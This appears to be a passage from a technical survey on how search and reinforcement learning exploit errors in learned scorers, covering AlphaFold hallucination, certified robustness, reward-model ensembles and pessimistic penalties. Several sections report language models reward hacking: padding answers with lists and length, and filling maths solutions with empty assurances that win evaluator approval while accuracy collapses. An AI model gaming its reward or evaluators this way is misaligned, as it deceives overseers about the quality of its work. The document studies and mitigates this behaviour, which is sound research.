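People can optimise a model's confidence score without intending to make the model fail. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the predicted local structure will match an experimental one. Protein designers can start with a random sequence, change a few amino acids at a time, and keep the changes that raise AlphaFold's confidence. They call this method hallucination.

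In 2022, Wicky, Milles and colleagues used such a search to design proteins made of several identical parts, and Dauparas and colleagues examined designs of this type in their paper on ProteinMPNN. Despite their high confidence scores, most of the designs were insoluble when bacteria produced them, and the median yield was 9 mg of soluble protein per litre of culture. ProteinMPNN is a second model, which proposes a sequence to fit the shape of a protein's backbone. When it wrote new sequences for the same kind of hallucinated backbones, the median yield rose to 247 mg. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble and 50 assembled into the intended number of parts.

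The predicted shapes were therefore often achievable, and much of the problem lay in the sequences. The search had found sequences that made AlphaFold confident, whereas ProteinMPNN had learned from known proteins which sequences go with which shapes. The low yields show that pLDDT, which does not estimate solubility, was a poor proxy for a usable protein under this search, but they do not show that AlphaFold's structural predictions were wrong.

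Searching on confidence does not always fail this badly. In 2021, Anishchenko and colleagues used an earlier predictor, trRosetta, to search for sequences with sharply defined predicted structures. Of the 129 designs they tested, 27 formed uniform proteins whose measured spectra agreed with the predictions. They determined the full structures of three, which all closely matched the predictions.

BindCraft (Pacesa et al., 2025) uses AlphaFold to search for proteins that bind to a chosen target. It then redesigns the parts of the protein that don't touch the target with a version of ProteinMPNN, and checks the result with a version of AlphaFold not used in the search. Between 10% and 100% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. These rates don't show how much the redesign and the check each contributed, and the second version of AlphaFold may share errors with the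 first.

### Guarantees against bounded changes

If an attacker can change the input only by a limited amount, a defender can prepare for the worst case. In the melting-point example from the first section, nine calibration residuals gave a margin of 4.0 degrees for 90% coverage. If no permitted change to the input can move the prediction by more than 3 degrees, an attack can increase the error by at most 3 degrees, so a margin of 7.0 degrees still gives at least 90% coverage.

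The hard part is to prove such a limit for a neural network. Gendler and colleagues, in their 2022 paper *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, did this with randomised smoothing, which replaces the network's score with its average over many noisy copies of the input. Two nearby inputs have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the average can't change abruptly. If the original score f lies between 0 and 1, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the total change to the input has length at most r, then

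|Φ⁻¹(f̄(x′)) − Φ⁻¹(f̄(x))| ≤ r/σ,

where f̄ is the smoothed score, x′ is the altered input and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an attacker can move a smoothed score of 0.9 no lower than 0.78 and no higher than 0.96. Gendler and colleagues widen the conformal threshold by r/σ on the transformed scale. In practice, a computer can only estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the original guarantee didn't allow for this error, and they corrected it.

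These sets can be very large. For the weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, the defender would have to allow for a shift of 10, and the prediction set for a picture with a score of 3 would include both labels. The guarantee also requires the input before the attack to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, so it does not cover a search that chooses the case itself. Prediction sets that account for shifts caused by policy updates need a different argument.

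In 2024, Emde and colleagues proposed a similar guarantee for calibration, called certified calibration, which gives an upper limit on the calibration error that an attacker can cause with bounded changes. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. With the limits above, an attacker who knows the right answers can lower the confidence of every correct answer to 0.78 and raise that of every wrong one to 0.96. Accuracy is then 100% at a confidence of 0.78 and zero at 0.96, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each level, is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.29. Certification proves that the error can't be larger than that, but an error this large already makes the confidence useless.

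### How far the parallel with ordinary search goes

A designer's search, like an attack, can find errors too rare for a random test to reveal. But a designer wants a high true value, and some of the increase in a design's score usually comes from real improvement, as with the selected options that turned out to be worth half of their estimates. An attacker gains only from error, so results from adversarial attacks exaggerate how badly an ordinary search of the same strength will usually go. However, a designer usually isn't restricted to small changes. A new protein may differ from every known one at most of its positions, so a guarantee for slight changes to a known input doesn't apply to it.

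The size of the change also affects whether developers already know the right answer. A slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so they can attack their own model, label the results without new measurements, and train the model on them. Feng and colleagues consider this method, called adversarial training, the only approach whose empirical robustness has held up over time. Protein designers can also search for their model's weak points, but they have to make and measure each protein before they can correct the model.

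Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of search that developers used during training. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the confidence of a network that had gone through standard adversarial training, that training gave no significant protection, because it had only optimised the network to keep its labels correct. Emde and colleagues instead trained on attacks that target calibration, and found that this can improve calibration.

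## Ensembles and the errors all their members share

Developers can't train a model against every search in advance, so they want a warning sign that works for any search. They usually use disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, because an answer that one model wrongly scores highly may well get lower scores from the others. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant method.

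The warning fails if the other models make the same mistake, as the members of the straight-line ensemble did. How well an ensemble protects against a search therefore depends on how much error its members share.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into two parts. Suppose J models score an answer, and the error of member j is

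e(j) = c + u(j),

where c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and u(j) is the individual error of member j. Suppose also that all these parts are independent and average zero over the possible answers, that each member's total error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then c has variance ρσ² and each u(j) has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the members' scores leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by J, so

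Var(mean error) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The true value and the shared error are the same for every member, so both cancel out of these distances. Only the individual errors remain, and

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ², so if the members are as accurate as before but disagree less, the error of their mean must be larger.

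With five members, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the mean error has a variance of 0.68 and the expected disagreement is 0.32. The effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate. Here it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding members with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

The expected overstatement for the best of K candidates is still at most √(2v ln K), but v is now the variance of the mean error.

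| Ensemble | Variance of mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective members | Limit on overstatement, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Infinitely many, ρ = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

For 1,000 candidates, an ensemble of five members with independent errors has the same limit as a single model scoring four candidates. If the members' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, the limit is that of a single model scoring about 110.

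Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, the chosen answer's true value is at most twice this limit below the best candidate's. Both results assume that very large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution. They still hold if the search depends on earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero given the search's full history. Repeated training can break this condition by moving towards answers that the whole ensemble scores too highly.

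Real reward models also differ in how strict they are. If one member scores every answer to a question two points lower than the others do, disagreement rises, but the same answer still has the highest mean. This problem arises in practice because people's comparisons between answers to the same question determine only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed it by training each model to keep the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

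### Whether disagreement locates the errors

The formulas above are averages over many answers, but a developer usually wants to know whether high disagreement on a particular answer means that its score is wrong. If the errors follow the model above and are normally distributed, it does not. Disagreement depends only on the differences between the members' errors, and those differences are independent of the mean error, even if the members share no error. Disagreement can identify bad scores only if some answers are harder to judge than others, so that the individual errors and the mean error tend to be large on the same answers, and this has to be tested empirically.

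Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, studied ensembles of reward models that predict which of two summaries people prefer. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and usually its own random resample of the data. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated against human choices.

Gleave and Irving measured the error on each comparison by treating the probabilities from a reward model trained on all the human data as the true ones. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels from this model. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation. The ensemble was calibrated on average, but its disagreement was only a rough guide to where it was wrong. The test didn't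 count errors that the ensemble shared with the model supplying the labels.

Disagreement didn't help to choose training data either. Gleave and Irving had an algorithm pick 4,096 comparisons for humans to label, and picking those the ensemble members disagreed on most worked no better than picking at random. They attribute this to the members all starting from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because each member stays close to that model, which also keeps the members close to one another.

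Afrin and Shihab tried something similar with a language model trained directly on preferences, comparing questions with high disagreement against random ones. Over three pairs of training runs, the score from a separate reward model was 0.023 higher on average with the high-disagreement questions (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). Three pairs are too few to tell whether the method helps.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

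Suppose every member gives a long summary a score of 7 and a short one a score of 5. These may be the true values, or both summaries may be worth 6 and every member may be adding a point for length and deducting one for brevity. In both cases, the scores are the same and the members have zero disagreement.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Let h be any function of the answer that averages zero. If we add h to the true values and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. So no statistic calculated from the scores can measure the shared error, however many members the ensemble has. To measure it, a developer needs either an assumption about what the shared error looks like or outside evidence about the true values, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. An anchor could be the known answer to a mathematics problem or the score from a reward model outside the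 ensemble.

Noise in the anchor looks exactly like shared error. If the anchor equals the true value plus noise η, subtracting it from a member's score gives that member's error minus η, so the same −η appears in every member's measured error. In the example with five members, anchor noise with a variance of 0.5 would raise the measured variance of the mean error from 0.68 to 1.18 and leave the disagreement at 0.32.

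Two anchors can solve this. Write ē for the mean error and η₁ and η₂ for the noise in the anchors. The developer calculates the mean error against each anchor and multiplies the results:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂.

If the two noise terms average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with ē, the last three terms average zero and the first gives the true variance. Afrin and Shihab simulated a case with a true variance of 0.625. As they raised the noise variance from 0 to 1, the estimate with one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, but the estimate with two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

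The simulation made the anchors independent, which is hard to achieve with real ones. If both anchors and all the members overrate long answers by the same amount, this error is part of ē, η₁ and η₂, and it cancels in both brackets. The estimate then leaves out the error the developer was looking for, and adding more anchors of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate reward model.

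### How much real reward models overlap

Afrin and Shihab's first audit used reward models from three families. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each question, the ensemble picked the answer with the highest mean score, and a separate reward model's score served as a proxy for the true value. An ensemble of four had 1.56 effective members when one language model wrote the answers and 1.49 when another did.

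This is weaker evidence of shared error than it seems, because the anchor was a single reward model with errors of its own. Suppose the four members were independent and the anchor was as noisy as each of them. With σ = 1, a member's measured error would have a variance of 2 and the mean's would have a variance of 1.25. The audit would then give 1.6 effective members instead of 4. Errors that the anchor shares with the ensemble also distort the result, because they cancel out of every measured error.

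In the same audit, increasing the ensemble from one member to four reduced the overstatement at K = 32 by a third with one answer-writing model and by almost half with the other. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. Afrin and Shihab treat these figures as descriptive, since the improvement could come from the particular models they added.

A second audit used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 ensembles that can be formed from five reward models on the same candidate answers. With 32 candidates per problem, the mean of all five models picked a correct answer to 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single models. The 95% interval for this gain runs from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The evidence that the ensemble reduced overstatement was much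 stronger.

About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the candidates, so the ensemble missed most of the correct answers it could have chosen. Other ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest and penalising disagreement, did not clearly beat the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

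This audit also allows a rough estimate of how much the models' errors overlap, using a better anchor. Afrin and Shihab used the exact answers as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. The estimated error variance was 0.0165 for a representative single model and 0.0096 for the mean of all five, a ratio of only 1.7. This low ratio again suggests that the models share much of their error, but the estimates come from just 80 pairs of answers.

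They then tried to turn such estimates into a guarantee that doesn't require normal errors. In the 855 cases they calculated, the median estimated variance was 0.017. The allowance for error in estimating it from 80 pairs was 0.61, about 36 times as large, so they could guarantee only that the loss in quality was at most 1, which is true of any choice when a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

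Even two anchors are hard to find outside mathematics. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where one model tended to rank highly the answers that the other ranked low. Developers most need reliable anchors for open-ended questions because they have no exact way to check the answers.

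### What ensembles gain under search

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported the most encouraging results for ensembles. They used the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger "gold" reward model stands in for people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, but with different random starting weights in the final layer and a different order of examples. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

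The search chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With clean labels, the gold score no longer fell as the search got stronger. With noisy labels, it still fell when the search used the mean of the five scores, but not when it used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four helped little.

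Reinforcement learning moved the policy towards answers on which the ensemble members disagreed. When the policy was trained on the mean score, disagreement nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. The policy was therefore exploiting errors that only some members made, and disagreement is a useful warning of such errors. When training included a penalty for disagreement, the increase with noisy labels was only about 20%.

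These ensembles worked well even though their members started from the same pretrained model. One likely reason is that the errors in the experiment were random label flips, which gave the members no consistent bias to learn. But if human raters prefer long answers even when the extra length adds nothing, every member trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute an ensemble needs by attaching three output layers to one shared network. This design also did better than a single reward model when measured against a gold model. But any error in the shared network affects all three outputs, so the design can only help with errors that arise in the output layers.

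Eisenstein and colleagues examined the effect of the common starting point directly, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, with nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest reward models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

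The models differed much more on answers that a search had picked. When one reward model chose the best of several answers, models from its own pretraining run scored that answer higher than models from other runs did. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two reward models from different runs disagreed more than half the time. Held-out accuracy therefore didn't show how differently the models would behave under a search.

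The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one written without selection. Each ensemble had five members and used their mean score.

| Reward model used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed gained 2 points, and changing the pretraining seed as well gained 4.7. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about the common starting model. But using different pretraining seeds is expensive because it means training several language models from scratch. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well, and neither did much better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because every reward model for that task gave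 high scores to very short summaries.

The larger reward model used to evaluate these results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated the results with a language model that was not trained on those data. Its ratings too favoured the ensembles over single models, but under reinforcement learning they showed more cases in which answers got worse as training moved the policy further from its starting point. The reward model had missed some of this damage, as an anchor does when it shares the ensemble's errors.

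### Errors that all members reward

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways in which reinforcement learning had exploited the ensembles. They found five, even though the members came from different pretraining runs:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of the answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
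- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled in length.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Training on individual members mostly produced the same changes. Three of the five members each led to the same rise in lists when used alone, so an error can survive averaging without affecting every member.

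Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation resembles the example of the straight lines. Ensembles can give good uncertainty estimates for answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences between members change which side an answer falls on. Reinforcement learning can move the answers far beyond that boundary, where all the members wrongly extrapolate in the same direction. For example, slightly longer summaries were a little more popular in the data, so every member may treat much longer ones as much better.

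In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found the same problem in an ensemble of language models from different developers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. For each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, even when the model evaluated its own solutions.

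When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these solutions exploit the evaluator's tendency to agree.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward rose. This is strong evidence of shared error because, when logarithms are averaged, one very low probability sharply lowers the result. If three evaluators gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gave it 0.01, the average reward would be the same as if all four had given it 0.31. The model could therefore get a high reward only with solutions that none of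 the evaluators firmly rejected. However, one of the four was the model in training, so only three were fixed outside models.

A small amount of outside evidence worked better than three extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the version in which the model evaluates its own solutions and included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable during the long training run when 10% of the problems included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The correct answers don't share the evaluator's bias, so they can correct an error that the other evaluators had missed. The method requires some problems with checkable answers, and the experiment covered only school mathematics.

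### Whether newer models change the picture

The experiments from 2022 and 2023 used small models by current standards. The reward models of Gleave and Irving and of Coste and colleagues had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble members had at most 3 billion. The gains may differ in size with current models. The two newer studies don't settle this because their models were also small. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model with 4 billion parameters, and Afrin and Shihab used answers from models with at most 1.5 billion.

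More recent evidence suggests that larger models share errors too. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 paper by Kohli, who tested nine leading language models from seven families as judges and found that they amounted to only about two independent votes. They also cite a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that errors were substantially correlated and that a different architecture or developer did not guarantee independence. Neither study tested what happens when a search targets the ensemble, but both make it unlikely that newer models alone will remove the problem.

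*RewardUQ* found that a model's size and starting point affect accuracy and calibration more than other choices do. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling, whereas most earlier work started from a general language model. Starting every member from a tuned model could make each one more accurate but also increase the share of their error that they have in common. *RewardUQ* evaluates its models on fixed sets of comparisons, so its calibration results don't show which starting point would hold up better under a search.

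## Penalising uncertainty and limiting the search

A developer who can't remove a model's errors can still make them harder for a search to exploit. One method is pessimism, which scores each option by a cautious value, usually the estimate minus k times the stated standard deviation. Another is to limit how far the search may move from the reference distribution, whatever the scores are. Pessimism requires an uncertainty estimate that is right in the places the search reaches, while limiting the search requires a reasonably safe reference distribution instead.

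### Why pessimism can work

The theory comes mostly from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of past data and can't try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, begin with a simple case in which the data cover some options better than others. Suppose one option has a true value of 1 and is measured 100 times, while 100 other options have a true value of 0 and are measured once each. Every measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The good option's average will be close to 1, but the highest of the other 100 estimates will be 2.51 on average, so a search for the highest estimate will almost never pick the good option.

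Suppose we subtract 3.28 standard errors from every estimate. If there are 100 independent errors, all of them fall within this margin 90% of the time. The good option then scores about 0.67 and the best of the others about −0.77. The good option now wins more than 99% of the time.

The general argument takes one line. As before, V(i) is the estimate for option i and μ(i) its true value. Let Γ(i) be the penalty, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. If s is the option with the highest penalised score and b is the best option, then

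μ(s) ≥ V(s) − Γ(s) ≥ V(b) − Γ(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2Γ(b).

The first and last steps hold because the penalty bounds the error, and the middle step holds because s has the highest penalised score. The search therefore loses at most twice the penalty at the best option. Uncertainty about the other options does not increase this bound, however many there are. For a policy that makes a sequence of decisions, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. They also show that, in a class of linear problems, no method can do much better with the same data.

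*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that algorithms often use a bonus for uncertainty when they can collect new data, and that the penalty reverses the sign of this bonus.

The proof requires the penalty to bound the error at every option at once. Jin and colleagues construct such a penalty for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It has the same form as a multiple of the spread among fitted straight lines, so it fails if the true relationship is curved, as in the earlier example where the overstatement reached 90 times the spread. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a valid bound is harder to design when the rewards are learned from human choices, because it must also cover the error in those rewards.

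A penalty can also be needlessly large. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares penalties based on the possible range of outcomes with those based on their observed variance. If outcomes can lie between 0 and 100 but have a standard deviation of 2, the main part of the range-based penalty is about 50 times larger than that of the variance-based penalty for the same amount of data.

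### When the stated uncertainty is too small

Suppose 1,000 options all have a true value of 0, and the model gives each estimate a standard deviation of 1. This is correct for 950 of the estimates, but the other 50 have a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the highest estimate in each group and its score with k = 2, averaged over many repetitions.

| Group | Highest estimate | Score with stated values | Score with correct values |
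|---|---|---|---|
| 950 options, real standard deviation 1 | 3.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 50 options, real standard deviation 3 | 6.75 | 4.75 | 0.75 |

With the stated values, the winner comes from the group of 50 more than 99% of the time and scores about 4.7 despite being worthless. Increasing k doesn't help, because every option has the same stated standard deviation and therefore gets the same penalty, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An ordinary check would hardly reveal the problem, since the model's 90% intervals contain the true value for about 88% of the options.

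Correct values would remove the advantage of the 50 options but only some of the overstatement. The winner would still score about 1.6, because two standard deviations cover most individual errors but not the largest of 1,000. Bounding all 1,000 errors at once with 95% probability requires a k of about 4.

Penalising uncertainty can steer a search towards options whose uncertainty is underestimated. Suppose instead that all 1,000 options have a true standard deviation of 3, and the model's estimate is correct for 950 of them but is 1 for the other 50. Without a penalty, the winner comes from those 50 only 5% of the time. With k = 2, it comes from them about three quarters of the time, because their penalty is 2 while the penalty for the others is 6. The penalty shifts the search from options with large errors towards options whose errors are large compared with their estimated standard deviation.

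In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces rewards where the members of an ensemble or a group of human raters disagree. Singha explicitly states the assumption this requires, that the average error in the reward is bounded by an increasing function of those two disagreements. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid worlds, but the raters were simulated, so the experiment's design determined where they disagreed. The assumption fails if real raters all prefer the same padded answers, just as it fails when all members of an ensemble share an error.

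### Penalties in learned simulators

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied pessimism to policies that train inside a learned simulator. At each step, the agent receives the reward

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where s is the current state, a is the action, and u estimates how wrong the simulator's prediction of the next state may be. If u is at least as large as the true error everywhere, and λ correctly converts errors in the prediction into lost reward, then a policy's penalised return in the simulator is never higher than its expected return in reality. Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy then does at least as well as any other policy, minus twice that policy's total penalty.

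In practice, nobody knows the true error. Yu and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks that each predict a normal distribution for the next state, and used the largest of the predicted standard deviations as an estimate of the error. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose. The estimate also leaves out differences between the networks' average predictions, so the penalty would be small if the networks all predicted small standard deviations but different next states.

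They tested the method on 12 datasets for simulated robots, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. The table also includes the method without the penalty and a policy that only imitates the data.

| Dataset | With penalty | Without penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 36.7 | 23.5 | 25.1 |
| Two-legged walker, medium and expert data | 44.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
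| One-legged hopper, medium and expert data | 23.7 | 56.0 | 111.9 |

The penalty raised the average score on 11 of the 12 datasets, although the results often varied widely between runs. With the penalty, the method could still learn behaviour that the data didn't contain. Given data from a robot that had learned to run, it taught the robot to jump, with a return of about 4,017. Without the penalty, the return was 2,971, and the best run in the data would have earned 1,809 for jumping.

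The exception is the hopper dataset in the last row, where half the data came from a fully trained policy. Imitation matched the expert there, while the penalised method scored less than a quarter as much. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include it. MOPO has still remained influential, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to policies for real robots.

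An algorithm can also plan for the worst member of an ensemble of simulators instead of subtracting a penalty. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, do this at each step and score 111.9 on the hopper's medium and expert data. The datasets may have changed since 2020, so the comparison with MOPO isn't strict, but it suggests that MOPO's low score came from its particular penalty and not from caution in general. Planning for the worst member still doesn't protect against errors that all the members make in the same direction.

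### Lowering the predictions a search would exploit

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, don't estimate uncertainty at all. During training, their method (COMs) repeatedly takes a measured design and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, to find a design that the surrogate may overvalue. It then adjusts the surrogate to lower the prediction there and raise the predictions at measured designs. The training loss is

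½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction at the designs found − average prediction on the data),

where α sets the amount of caution. After training, the real search also takes 50 steps, so it doesn't go further than the training searches did.

This resembles adversarial training, but nobody has to measure the designs found, because the method treats them all as suspect and lowers their predictions, including those of any good designs. Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, and under several assumptions about the network and the true function, the predictions at such designs are on average no higher than the true values. The prediction for a single design can still be too high.

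The surrogate also has to be flexible. Suppose the true curve is 2x − x², measured between 0 and 1, and the training search moves every design up by 1. The true values at the new designs average 2/3, the same as in the data. A straight line avoids overstating them on average only if its slope is zero or negative, but then it no longer shows that the curve rises with x within the data. A neural network can fit this rise and bend down outside the data.

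On seven design problems, COMs had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble. COMs were the only method to beat the best training design on every problem. Part of their lead comes from the hopping-robot controller, whose benchmark has the bug. On the eight-letter DNA problem, where an ordinary search already works well, COMs scored 0.945 and the ensemble method scored 0.986. These scores are for the best of 128 designs, so they don't show how good a typical design was or whether its prediction was cautious.

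### Penalties on uncertain rewards

Coste and colleagues had tried three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They describe what is known about an answer's reward r with a probability distribution p, then let an imaginary adversary replace p with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence. The worst case is the effective reward

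min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). For example, an answer with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 has an effective reward of 3 when β = 1 and 4.5 when β = 4. The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible score as β shrinks towards zero.

The normal formula can be badly wrong when β is small. Suppose eight members of an ensemble score an answer 8 and the other two score it 2. With β = 10, the exact formula and the normal one both give about 6.5. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 2.8, but the normal one gives 0.4, which is lower than any member's score.

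Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty that RLHF already applies, so that the developer has no extra setting to choose. They say the two need not be equal, so this is a convenient default and not a consequence of the theory. The minus sign in the uncertainty penalty comes from assuming an adversary, not from probability theory alone, and another derivation in the same paper gives μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty. The paper's results are mathematical, and Hahami and colleagues stress that the effective reward is only as informative as the distribution p. In the formula for a normal distribution, if an answer's real standard deviation is 3 but its stated one is 1, the penalty is only a ninth of what it should be.

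In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In their example, the reward model gives a long, padded answer 20 points and a useful short one 8. The group mean is 9, so training pushes the language model towards the padded answer and slightly away from the useful one.

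Their reward model predicts a range of quantiles for the reward instead of a single score, and conformal prediction turns these into an interval. They treat the width of the interval as noise and multiply each answer's advantage over the group by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

This is the multiplier from Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula, with the group mean as the prior mean. An answer with a wide interval therefore has little influence on training. The method converts the interval's full width to noise, but under a normal distribution it should use half the width. This makes the noise variance four times too large and the method more cautious than its own assumptions require.

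Pan and colleagues used three datasets of rated answers to test how well the reward model predicts the ratings for the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals. The table shows what share of the variation in those ratings the predictions explain.

| Dataset | New method | Best competitor | No uncertainty estimate, random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.543 | 0.527 | 0.357 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.563 |
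| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.850 |

The intervals help identify reliable scores on ordinary test data. According to the abstract, they also reduce reward hacking, but the main experiments don't involve training a language model against the reward model, and the paper leaves broader tests of that kind to future work. The calibration data come from the same distribution as the training data, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies once training has changed the language model's answers.

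Banerjee and colleagues trained language models with a penalty that depends on the reward's variance. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is larger on answers with uncertain rewards. In a simulated choice among three options, with the correct variances supplied, using them reduced the chance of ending up worse than the reference policy from 39% to 0.15%. Across 80 training runs of each kind per model, the new method gave more consistent results than ordinary training. Banerjee and colleagues note that it may gain less when the reward estimates happen to be accurate.

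### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty does not depend on how uncertain a score is. The best policy under it multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), where U is the proxy score and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, a 10-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000. A strict limit on the divergence gives a firmer bound. If the errors are normal with a variance of 1, a limit of 2 keeps the average error at or below √(2 × 2) = 2, by the bound given earlier. Neither the penalty nor the limit offers this protection when the errors are heavy-tailed.

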